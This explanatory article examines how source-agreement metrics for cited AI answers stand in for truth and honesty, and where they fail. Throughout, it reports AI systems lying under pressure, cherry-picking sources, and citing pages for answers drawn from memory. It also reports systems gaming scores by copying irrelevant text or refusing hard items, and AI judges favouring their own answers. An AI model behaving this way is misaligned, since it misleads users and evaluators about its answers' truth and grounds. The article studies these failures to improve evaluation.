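# Judging AI answers by their agreement with sources: how the measure stands in for honesty and where it fails

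## What checking an answer against its sources does and does not establish

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It is trained on an enormous amount of text, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, retain much of what that text contained. The model can therefore answer many questions from memory, but that memory has gaps and goes out of date, so many systems now fetch documents first and have the model use them to answer. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The answers usually include citations, so an obvious way to grade them is to compare each statement with the text it cites.

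Comparing an answer with its sources takes little effort, and people often use the result as a proxy for whether the answer is true and whether the model was honest in giving it. Strictly speaking, the comparison doesn't measure truth or honesty, which are both much harder to measure.

### How a model answers from documents

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early OpenAI system that answers questions using web pages it finds. The model receives a question and the text of a web page, and replies with commands to run a search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. Each quoted passage is added to a list of references. When the browsing ends, the model receives the question and the list, and writes its answer. In simpler systems the model doesn't browse, and a search program puts the few passages closest to the question into the model's input. In both designs, a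 sentence in the answer can come from the passages or from what the model learned in training, and nothing in the design forces the model to use the passages.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) represents a citation as a pair (*s*, *a*), linking a statement *s* to a retrieved document *a*. The citation can be wrong even when *s* is true.

To check thousands of such pairs, evaluators often use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. It takes the document and the statement and returns a score for support. An AI judge, which is a language model instructed to grade, can do the same job. Evaluators then commonly report citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

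Developers can also use scores like these to train the model. A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to give an answer a single score. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers to the same question, and trained reward models on about 16,000 of them. They scaled the scores so that a lead of one point meant people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Such scores can be used to pick the best of 64 generated answers. They can also be used in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any mistakes that the reward model scores highly. Nakano and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because with too much training the scores can easily stop matching what people want.

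### Four questions about one cited sentence

Suppose someone asks when the Harbour Museum (an invented one) opens on Sundays. It opened at 10 until last spring and now opens at 11. An old, undated page still on its website gives the time as 10. The exchange could go four ways.

| What happens | Does the cited page support the statement? | Is it true? | Does the model have reason to believe it? | Did the cited page produce it? |
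|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stale page.** The system fetches only the old page, and the model answers "10" from it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Ignored notice.** The system also fetches this year's notice, which gives 11. The model has every reason to trust the notice, but answers "10" and cites the old page | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Memory.** The model picked up "10" from a travel guide in training and would have written it whatever the page contained. It cites the old page | Yes | No | Yes | No |
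| **Wrong link.** The model takes "11" from the notice but cites the old page | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first three cases, the reader sees the same sentence with the same link, and the entailment model compares the same two texts and returns the same score. Yet the stale page leads to an innocent mistake, the ignored notice leads to something close to a lie, and the memory case gives a false impression of where the answer came from. If the museum had never changed its hours, the stale-page exchange would have a yes in every column, and the score would still be the same. A support check marks down only the wrong-link case, which is also the only one where the visitor arrives at the right time.

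Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Most evaluation doesn't test for the causal effect. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees, its after-the-fact citation can be correct, in that the document supports the statement, even though the document had no effect on the answer.

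Papers use different names for a source's support for an answer, including "attribution", "groundedness", "citation correctness" and "faithfulness". Wallat and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" for the causal condition, that the model relied on the source it cites. Anyone comparing two published "faithfulness" scores needs to check which property each one measures.

### The "according to" test

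The first column has a careful definition. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, set out a standard that they named Attributable to Identified Sources. In the simple case it concerns a standalone proposition *s*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time *t* at which to read it. The pair (*s*, *t*) meets the standard if and only if:

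1. the system supplies, along with *s*, a set of parts *P* of some body of documents *K*; and
2. a generic hearer would, at a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*.

Real answers rarely make sense on their own. A chatbot is more likely to reply "it opens at 10", which nobody can check without knowing what "it" is. The full definition therefore uses the explicature *E*(*c*, *s*), a paraphrase of *s* that keeps the truth conditions *s* has in its context *c* but makes sense without the earlier conversation. Here the explicature would be "The Harbour Museum opens at 10 on Sundays". The system must still supply *P*. The sentence must have an explicature, the explicature must be a standalone proposition (so a question fails), and the hearer must affirm "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)".

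The test allows some inference. If a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968, an answer can attribute to that passage the claim that he was 25 at the release, even though the passage doesn't state his age. It is less clear how much a hearer may add. Rashkin and colleagues consider three film running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes, cited as evidence that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. The "generic hearer" is an idealisation, and actual raters differ in background and expertise.

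To apply the definition, Rashkin and colleagues gave each output to five trained annotators. The annotators first judged, without seeing the source, whether they could understand everything in the output. They then read the source and judged whether it fully supported the output. The order matters because a rater who can see the source tends to fill gaps in a vague answer. An output failed if it slightly changed a detail, left out important context, or contained a single unsupported span.

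The test is strict, but it covers only the relation between the answer and its source. An answer based on the old museum page passes because "According to this page, the Harbour Museum opens at 10 on Sundays" is accurate even if the hours have since changed. The definition fixes a time for reading the statement but sets no condition on the age of the source, *P*.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute judgements of factuality. They treat the source as a given reference and leave its quality to separate measures that can be used alongside theirs. They also assume that a working system may select its sources for trustworthiness. This approach is sensible, and it lets a rater judge a summary of a news article without having to verify the article's reporting. But someone still has to assess the sources, and anyone who reports only the support score is assuming that they are right.

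### Why evaluators use support anyway

The alternative is to check directly whether an answer is true, which is hard for open-ended questions. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and Nakano and colleagues observe that a rater often needs expertise even with a search engine. Their own labellers had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, meaning false statements that look plausible at a glance.

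"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" gives three reasons for having the model collect references and judging its answers against them. First, people find it much easier to evaluate how well sources support a claim than to evaluate the claim on its own. Second, it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, so labellers agree more often and the model learns more from each label. Third, readers can follow the references themselves. Rashkin and colleagues' study partly supports the second reason, since their annotators reached moderate to high agreement across several kinds of task.

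An answer with a checkable source is more useful to a careful reader than one without, and a system whose citations fail the "according to" test has a real defect. But Nakano and colleagues also wrote that "references are far from a panacea". Their procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick sources that labellers would find convincing, whether or not those sources fairly represented the evidence.

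Nakano and colleagues also showed that a poor source can lead a model to a false answer. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. One asks whether you will succeed at something if you dream of doing it and make a wish. GPT-3, the model underneath WebGPT, replied that it had no comment. WebGPT, which could search the web, falsely affirmed that you can make "a wish come true by the power of thought". Retrieval still helped across the whole set, where 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3's. Nakano and colleagues add that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

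### What honesty requires

The difference between the stale page and the ignored notice is a matter of honesty. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties of a system that people often run together. For every statement *S*:

- Truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.

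A system that states only what it believes, and believes only what is true, states only truths. Honesty alone does not guarantee this. In the stale-page example, the model states what it believes, but the belief is false. A support check tests a different property, that if the system states *S*, then its cited text implies *S*. Passing that check does not establish that the system's statements are true, that it believes them, or that its beliefs are true.

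*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it consistently gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive. The benchmark presents the same proposition to a model once in a scenario that gives it a motive to state a falsehood, and several times neutrally. An AI judge extracts the position that each reply takes. The benchmark counts a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, and an inaccuracy if the belief contradicts the facts.

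Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Lie rates among the listed models ranged from 27% to 63%. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates no longer describe current systems, but the correlations show that greater accuracy need not bring greater honesty.

Honesty is also harder to enforce than truth. Evans and colleagues point out that a grader must first establish what a system believes, and that a developer could build a system too opaque for anyone to tell. They also describe a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and some falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Retrieval makes something similar easy, because a system that never fetches the museum's new notice can sincerely report the old hour.

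A model can state only what it believes and still mislead. Suppose it has read both pages and writes, "The museum's website gives 10 o'clock." The sentence is true and supported, and the model has every reason to believe it, but it leaves out what the other page says, and the visitor will arrive an hour early. Ren and colleagues deliberately count only explicit falsehoods, so this omission would pass their test. Evans and colleagues cover it under a wider standard, broad truthfulness, which requires a system to avoid using true statements to mislead and to be open about the limits of its knowledge.

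Developers' own standards lean towards the wider notion. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. What the model does includes answering from memory and then finding a link. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts these values, which he reads as rules of action, with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

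A usable definition of honesty for cited answers therefore requires the model to say what it has reason to believe and not to misrepresent its grounds. In the case of the ignored notice, the model fails the first requirement. In the memory case, it meets the first but fails the second, because it cites the old page as the source of an answer that came from somewhere else.

### The arithmetic of a support score

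Pick a statement at random from a system's answers. Its cited text either supports it or does not, so

P(true) = P(true | supported) P(supported) + P(true | unsupported) P(unsupported),

where the bar means "given that the statement is". A support score estimates P(supported), which also fixes P(unsupported), since the two add up to one. It gives no information about the two conditional probabilities. The first depends largely on the quality of the sources, and the second on how good the model's memory and reasoning are when it departs from them. The same identity holds with "honest" in place of "true", and there too the score supplies only P(supported).

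Ranking systems by the share of their statements that sources support can put a less accurate system first if its sources are poor. Suppose system A has support for 95% of its statements but draws on poor pages, so that only 80% of its supported statements are true, along with half of the unsupported ones. The share of all its statements that are true is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 78.5%. System B has support for only 80% of its statements, but its sources are better. If 97% of its supported statements and 60% of the rest are true, its overall share is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 89.6%.

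A developer can also use the identity to decide where to spend effort. If System A had a perfect support score and everything else stayed fixed, its rate of true statements would rise by 1.5 percentage points. If it kept its current support score but found sources that made 90% of its supported statements true, the rate would rise by 9.5 points.

Everything else is unlikely to stay fixed once the score is used as a reward. Suppose a model makes 100 statements. Its sources support 80 of them, of which 76 are true. The other 20 have no support, but 15 are true, and 10 of those correct outdated pages, such as giving the museum's hour as 11 when the cited page lists 10. In total, 91 statements are true. If training the model to agree with its citations leads it to replace those 10 corrections with what the pages contain, support rises from 80% to 90%, but the number of true statements falls from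 91 to 81.

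## Scoring support, and why copying scores well

An evaluator estimates what share of a system's statements its sources support by splitting each answer into statements, deciding which of them need a source, pairing those with the text they cite, judging whether the text supports the statement in each pair, and combining the judgements into one number. Evaluators can do each step differently, so the same answer can get very different scores.

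### From an answer to a score

Suppose someone asks about visiting the Harbour Museum, and a chatbot replies, "Happy to help! The museum opens at 10 on Sundays and closes at 5. Entry is free." The reply cites page A after the second sentence and page B after the third. Page A gives the opening time but not the closing time. Page B confirms that entry is free.

| What the evaluator counts | Supported | Score |
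|---|---|---|
| Every sentence | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Every sentence about the outside world | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Every separate claim about the outside world | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| The whole answer, which passes only if all its claims have support | 0 of 1 | 0% |

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang count sentences rather than claims, because there is no clear linguistic definition of a single claim. Sentences are easy to count, but a half-supported sentence gets no credit. It can also be unclear whether a citation at the end of a sentence covers all of it.

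Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the outside world, including "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They exempt questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself. Other evaluators also exempt opinions, so a model can avoid the check by wording a claim as an opinion.

The next choice is how much text to compare with each statement. Commercial search tools usually cite a whole web page. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) divides its documents into 100-word passages and allows at most three citations per statement, so that a person can check them quickly. Some benchmarks compare the answer with one long document and don't use citations, so they can't detect a wrong citation.

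How the judgements are combined matters most for long answers. If an answer makes 20 claims, and each independently has a 98% chance of being supported, the average claim-level score is 98%. Only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of such answers pass under the whole-answer rule.

### Citation recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues define citation recall as

recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (statements that need a source).

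For precision, let *N* be the number of citations in the answer and *T*fs the number that fully support their statements by themselves. Let *T*ps be the number that support only part of a statement, counting them only where the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Then

precision = (*T*fs + *T*ps) / *N*.

The second term protects a system that combines sources. If one page links cycling to a healthier heart and another links it to lower cholesterol, neither fully supports a sentence that mentions both benefits, but a reader needs both pages. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

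F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The paper works through three short answers of three statements each.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statements have three, three and two citations. In each group, one citation fully supports the statement and the others earn no credit | 3/3 | 3/8 | 0.55 |
| The first statement has two citations that each support part of it and together support all of it. The second has one citation, which doesn't support it. The third has none | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
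| The first statement has two citations that fully support it and one that doesn't. The other two statements have none | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |

Recall alone would reward a system for citing every page on the web after each sentence, which precision is meant to prevent. But the last two answers get identical scores, even though one attaches a useless citation to an unsupported statement and the other leaves that statement uncited. The uncited statement is arguably safer for the reader, because a link suggests that someone has checked it.

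### Word overlap

The cheapest way to judge support is to count the words that the answer and the source have in common. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) uses a measure called Knowledge F1. It compares a chatbot's reply with the passage that a person relied on when writing a reply to the same message:

Knowledge F1 is 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*), where *p* is the number of words the reply shares with the passage divided by the number of words in the reply, and *r* is the same number of shared words divided by the number of words in the passage.

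Suppose the passage reads "The museum opens at 10 on Sundays". The reply "The museum opens at 11 on Sundays" shares six of its seven words with the passage and scores 0.86, despite contradicting it. "Sunday visitors can enter from ten o'clock" has the right meaning but scores 0, because no word matches exactly.

ROUGE is an older family of overlap measures that usually compare an answer with a reference text written by a person. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Gao and colleagues tested it on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. ChatGPT's answers scored 20.6, and returning the top search result unchanged scored 19.1. But the search results contained only 3% of the key claims in the human answers, compared with 12% for ChatGPT's answers.

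QUIP-Score, which Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) introduce in *According to*, measures direct quotation. For an answer *Y* and a collection of texts *C*,

QUIP(*Y*; *C*) = (25-character strings in *Y* that also occur in *C*) / (all 25-character strings in *Y*).

Twenty-five characters is about five words. Whole Wikipedia pages scored 99.9% against Wikipedia, while documents from a general web collection scored 17%. When Weller and colleagues checked samples of a model's answers by hand, they found false or invented claims in 20% of those scoring below 0.25 and 6% of those scoring above 0.75. So quotation can be a useful sign of accuracy when the collection is reliable and the questions suit it. The score doesn't show which page a quotation came from or whether it answers the question. These limits matter more when developers use the score in training. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) does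 this by treating the answer with the higher QUIP-Score as the preferred one.

### Entailment models

An entailment model can detect a paraphrase. Its output φ(*c*, *s*) is 1 if the model classifies text *c* as implying statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues built ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically. It uses an 11-billion-parameter entailment model called TRUE and has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets.

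In ALCE, a statement *s* with citations *C* has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. A citation *c* is irrelevant if both of these hold:

1. φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so *c* does not support the statement alone; and
2. φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, so the remaining citations support it without *c*.

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. ALCE averages recall over the statements in each answer and precision over the citations.

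This rule can give a very different score from Liu and colleagues' definition. Suppose the answer states that the museum opens at 10 and closes at 5, and cites three pages. Pages A and B both give the opening time, and page C gives the closing time. Under ALCE's rule, A is irrelevant because B and C are enough to support the statement, and B is irrelevant because A and C are enough. Only C counts, so precision is 1/3. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, all three pages count because each supports part of the statement and together they support all of it, so precision is 3/3.

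Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalises partial support, and they found no model that could reliably detect such support. Published scores can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one GPT-3.5 system's precision was 39.5% under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under another, while its recall barely changed, from 23.7% to 26.1%.

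ALCE agreed with human judges on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. Its average scores matched theirs more closely than its individual decisions did. On one dataset, ChatGPT's citation recall was 74.7% according to human judges and 75.3% according to ALCE. Gao and colleagues then generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. ALCE's recall score rose to 83.9%, but the human score rose only to 79.3%. About half of the apparent gain came from selecting answers that the entailment model overrated.

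An entailment model fails to detect answers that came from memory, and it can also score good answers low. On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the key claims when it answered from memory and 12.0% when it was given retrieved passages. But citation recall was 15.5% for the answers from memory, after evaluators attached the best-matching passages to them, and 51.1% for the answers written from passages.

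### AI judges

An AI judge can read longer documents and follow more detailed instructions than most entailment models can. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark of 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The model must answer a request using only that document. Several AI judges then decide whether the document supports every part of the answer that needs support.

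The wording of the judge's instructions makes a large difference. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven versions on 402 answers that people had labelled. When asked for a single verdict on the whole answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 95% of the answers that weren't well supported. Its verdicts still matched the human labels 82% of the time, because most of the answers were well supported.

A stricter version required the judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of a source, and to quote the evidence for any sentence it labeled supported or contradictory. The share of bad answers that Gemini passed fell to 56%. Models also rated their own answers about 3% higher than those of other models, so the benchmark averages scores from judges made by different companies.

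### What a copied passage scores

Copying scores well because of a property all these methods share. Suppose someone asks when the Harbour Museum opens on Sundays, and the system answers with two sentences copied from the museum's website, citing the page after each: "The museum stands on the east quay. A shipowner founded it in 1902."

A text implies itself, so φ = 1 for both pairs. Recall is 2/2, precision is 2/2 and F1 is 1. If those two sentences are the whole source passage, Knowledge F1 is also 1, and QUIP-Score is 1 if the passage is in the collection. A human judge applying the "according to" test would have to pass both sentences too. The formulas don't include the question or the museum's real opening hours.

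A false passage does just as well, so copying the opening time from the museum's old page would also earn full marks.

Gao and colleagues ran this test on ALCE, using questions with several correct short answers. One fake system returned the top search result as its answer and cited it. Another returned only the first two sentences of that result.

| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correct short answers included | Fluency |
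|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.6 | 63.0 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Whole top passage | 99.4 | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| Its first two sentences | 98.7 | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

They conclude that ALCE withstands such shortcuts because its other measures penalize them. That's true of the benchmark as a whole, but the margin is small. Copying the whole passage comes within about five points of ChatGPT on correctness, and loses mostly on a fluency measure that is sensitive to length. The two-sentence copy beats ChatGPT on fluency, so it loses only on correctness. Measuring correctness requires a list of right answers, which a developer rarely has for real users' questions.

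### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues saw what may be the same effect in commercial products. In February and March 2023 they ran 1,450 queries on each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. The queries included past Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators first rated how helpful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5, and then checked its citations.

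On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. These figures are old (the next section covers recent audits of research agents), but the comparison between systems is still useful. The last column gives BLEU, which here measures how closely the wording of supported sentences matched the evidence on the cited page.

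| System | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Across the four systems, the correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest rating.

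Liu and colleagues trace this to copying. Copied sentences nearly always have support, but they may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately. Systems that copied more closely tended to have higher precision, with a correlation of 0.80.

Four systems are too few to establish the explanation. With a sample of four, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities are equally likely to show any correlation from −1 to 1. Chance alone would produce a value at least as extreme as −0.96 about 4% of the time, and one at least as extreme as 0.80 about 20% of the time. Perplexity also copied the least but had the second-highest precision. The usefulness ratings differed by at most 0.28 points, and they measured how helpful answers appeared to people who had not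 yet checked them. The Bing example shows how copying can raise precision, but the audit can't show how much of the difference between systems copying explains.

### The trade-off in summaries

Research on summarisation provides better evidence. *FEQA* (2020) noted that programs which build summaries from whole source sentences are largely faithful because they copy. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) tested this effect by controlling how much a model copied.

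Researchers sorted the training examples in a set of news headlines into four groups by how many of each headline's words came from the article. They trained a version of the same model on each group, without targeting faithfulness, and asked people whether its headlines were faithful to the articles. The version that copied least took 50% of its words from the article, and people judged 72% of its headlines faithful. The version that copied most took 87% of its words from the article, and people judged 89% of its headlines faithful.

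Using the four versions as a control, an evaluator can check whether a new method makes summaries more faithful than a plain model that copies the same amount. Loss truncation, one method that Ladhak and colleagues examined, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of copied words from 76.1% to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest control models gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% at that level of copying, slightly better than loss truncation achieved.

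The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to pick the best of the four headlines for each article, favouring those that were faithful and copied least, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful and only 64% of their words came from the article. Headlines chosen by a program they trained for the task took 64.6% of their words from the article and were 84.2% faithful, about 2.5 points above the control line. A model can therefore reword a source accurately, but an evaluator who reports only faithfulness can't distinguish that skill from copying.

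### How two leaderboards respond

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has run a public ranking of summarisation errors since 2023. In the FAQ published with its original *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the company begins its answer with "Absolutely" to the question of whether a program that simply copied and pasted would get a perfect score.

The current version, which Vectara launched around the release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, uses more than 7,700 articles. A detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The instructions now limit summaries to 20% of the article's length. That rules out copying the whole article, but a model could copy the opening fifth of each one and still score almost perfectly. The ranking lists average summary length but doesn't count it in the hallucination rate.

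A model can also improve its score by refusing articles, because the hallucination rate covers only those it agrees to summarise. Suppose a model would make errors on 10 articles out of 100. If it refuses five of those 10, its rate falls from 10% to 5/95, or 5.3%. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate and restricts its main chart to models that answer at least 95% of the time, a limit this model would just meet.

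FACTS Grounding more directly penalizes answers that ignore the request. Asked why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". That reply is useless, even though the document supports it. AI judges now also decide whether each answer deals with the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. In the original version, an answer failed this check only if all three judges agreed. Even under that lenient rule, scores fell by 1–5% and the top two models swapped places.

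*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which keeps the rule and uses newer judges. This version should catch a copied passage that is irrelevant to the question, but it can't catch a relevant passage that is false, because the task forbids models from using outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document.

The results also show that agreeing with a document and finding the right answer are different abilities. On Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. On FACTS Search, where models look up answers that the evaluators already know, o3 scored 74.8% and Gemini scored 63.9%. The two tests use different questions, so the reversal doesn't prove that o3's unsupported statements were true. But a buyer who used the Grounding scores to choose between them as search assistants would have picked the one that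 scored lower on FACTS Search.

### How far to trust the scorer

All of these scores depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their new judges with human ratings of 320 answers, 252 of which people considered fully supported. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 210 of those 252 answers and 35 of the other 68. GPT-5 was stricter, accepting 183 of the supported answers and 22 of the others. A judge that accepted every answer would be useless, but it would have agreed with people more often than either model did.

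Errors like these shrink real differences. If *g* is the true share of supported answers, a judge with Gemini's error rates would report

score = 0.83*g* + 0.51(1 − *g*).

If a system improved from 80% to 90%, its score would rise from 77% to 80%. The errors may also favour copying. Gemini rejected one good answer in six, whereas ALCE's entailment model accepted almost every copied sentence. If AI judges accept exact copies about as reliably, a system could raise its score by replacing accurate paraphrases with quotations, without improving actual support.

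A judge's errors vary from one set of answers to another, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction everywhere. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on collections of answers that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. It measured their accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported statement above a random unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1. The table shows four of the scorers. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words, and MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents.

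| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on short claims but scored close to chance on LFQA, where simple word overlap did far better. Long answers can't fully explain this, since the same model came first on HAGRID. LFQA's much longer evidence passages may contribute, but Ding and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause. A different entailment model reached 0.72 on LFQA, so the poor result doesn't apply to entailment models in general.

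Picking the scorer with the best average on other datasets didn't help. Ding and colleagues tried this with the first four datasets in the table, leaving out each in turn. The chosen scorer fell an average of 0.17 short of the best scorer on the left-out dataset. MiniCheck was the safest fixed choice, with an average shortfall of 0.04.

They also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as an AI judge. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on all four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the items. Adding a second AI judge is a weak safeguard. When Claude and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items, their agreement with each other was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with people was only about 0.47.

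The audit covers English text and individual statements, so it doesn't show that a poor scorer would rank whole systems incorrectly. Its advice is still sound. Before relying on a scorer, an evaluator should have people label a sample of the answers to be graded, compare several scorers on that sample, and publish the chosen scorer's error rates with the results. Because copying scores well, the sample should include some copied passages that don't answer the question.

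## Checking that a quotation or citation is used in its proper sense

A source can contain the exact words an answer quotes without supporting the answer's claim. Readers often need the rest of the sentence or page, and sometimes other documents, to understand what the author meant.

### Six ways to misuse a real source

Suppose each of these answers about the Harbour Museum cites a real page and copies words from it accurately.

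| What goes wrong | The cited page | The answer | Does an entailment model catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost qualifier | "Entry is free on the first Sunday of each month" | The museum never charges: "Entry is free" | Only if it sees the whole sentence |
| Different group or date | "In 2019, most school groups enjoyed their visit" | Visitors like the museum today: "most school groups enjoyed their visit" | Usually |
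| Reported view | "A rival dealer insists that the figurehead is a fake. Two laboratories have dated it to 1740" | "The figurehead is a fake" | Only if it sees the surrounding text |
| Satire or fiction | An April Fools' Day post: "We now charge visitors by weight" | Heavier visitors pay more: "We now charge visitors by weight" | Rarely |
| Right topic, missing fact | "The café serves coffee all day" | A coffee costs £3: "The café serves coffee all day" | Yes |
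| One study from several | A study finding that the museum increased local trade, when three others found no effect | The museum increased local trade, with a quotation from that one study | No |

An exact-match check, which searches the source for the quoted words, passes all six because it catches only wording that the model has altered or made up. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union and BBC study of news answers, has several examples of such wording. Asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Perplexity quoted a statement that "EU membership criteria remain unmet". The European Parliament's actual words were that the criteria "are not up for negotiation".

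How much an entailment model catches depends on how much text it receives. An evaluator who gives it only the quoted words, perhaps to save money, will miss a dropped qualifier or a view that the source only reports. Satire can pass the check even when the model reads the whole page, because the text does imply the claim. Catching it requires knowing what kind of document the page is. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from one of the broadcaster's comedy segments as evidence. An advertising slogan, such as Red Bull's claim that it gives you wings, can pass in the same way.

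A cherry-picked study is the hardest case because the citation is accurate. An evaluator can discover the problem only by looking for the studies the answer left out.

### Exact quotations in medical answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how often an exact quotation fully supports a claim. They gave 14 models 222 synthetic medical questions and relevant sections of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to include a word-for-word quotation from those sections after every clinical claim.

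A program checked that each quotation was in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. An AI judge, given only the question, the claim and its quotations, then decided whether the quotations supported every point in the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, the judge's chance-corrected agreement was 0.86 with one human annotator and 0.81 with another.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | Claims with full support after a second search |
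|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a patient about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation cited for this advice covered the aspirin, the dose and the reason for taking it, but not when to start.

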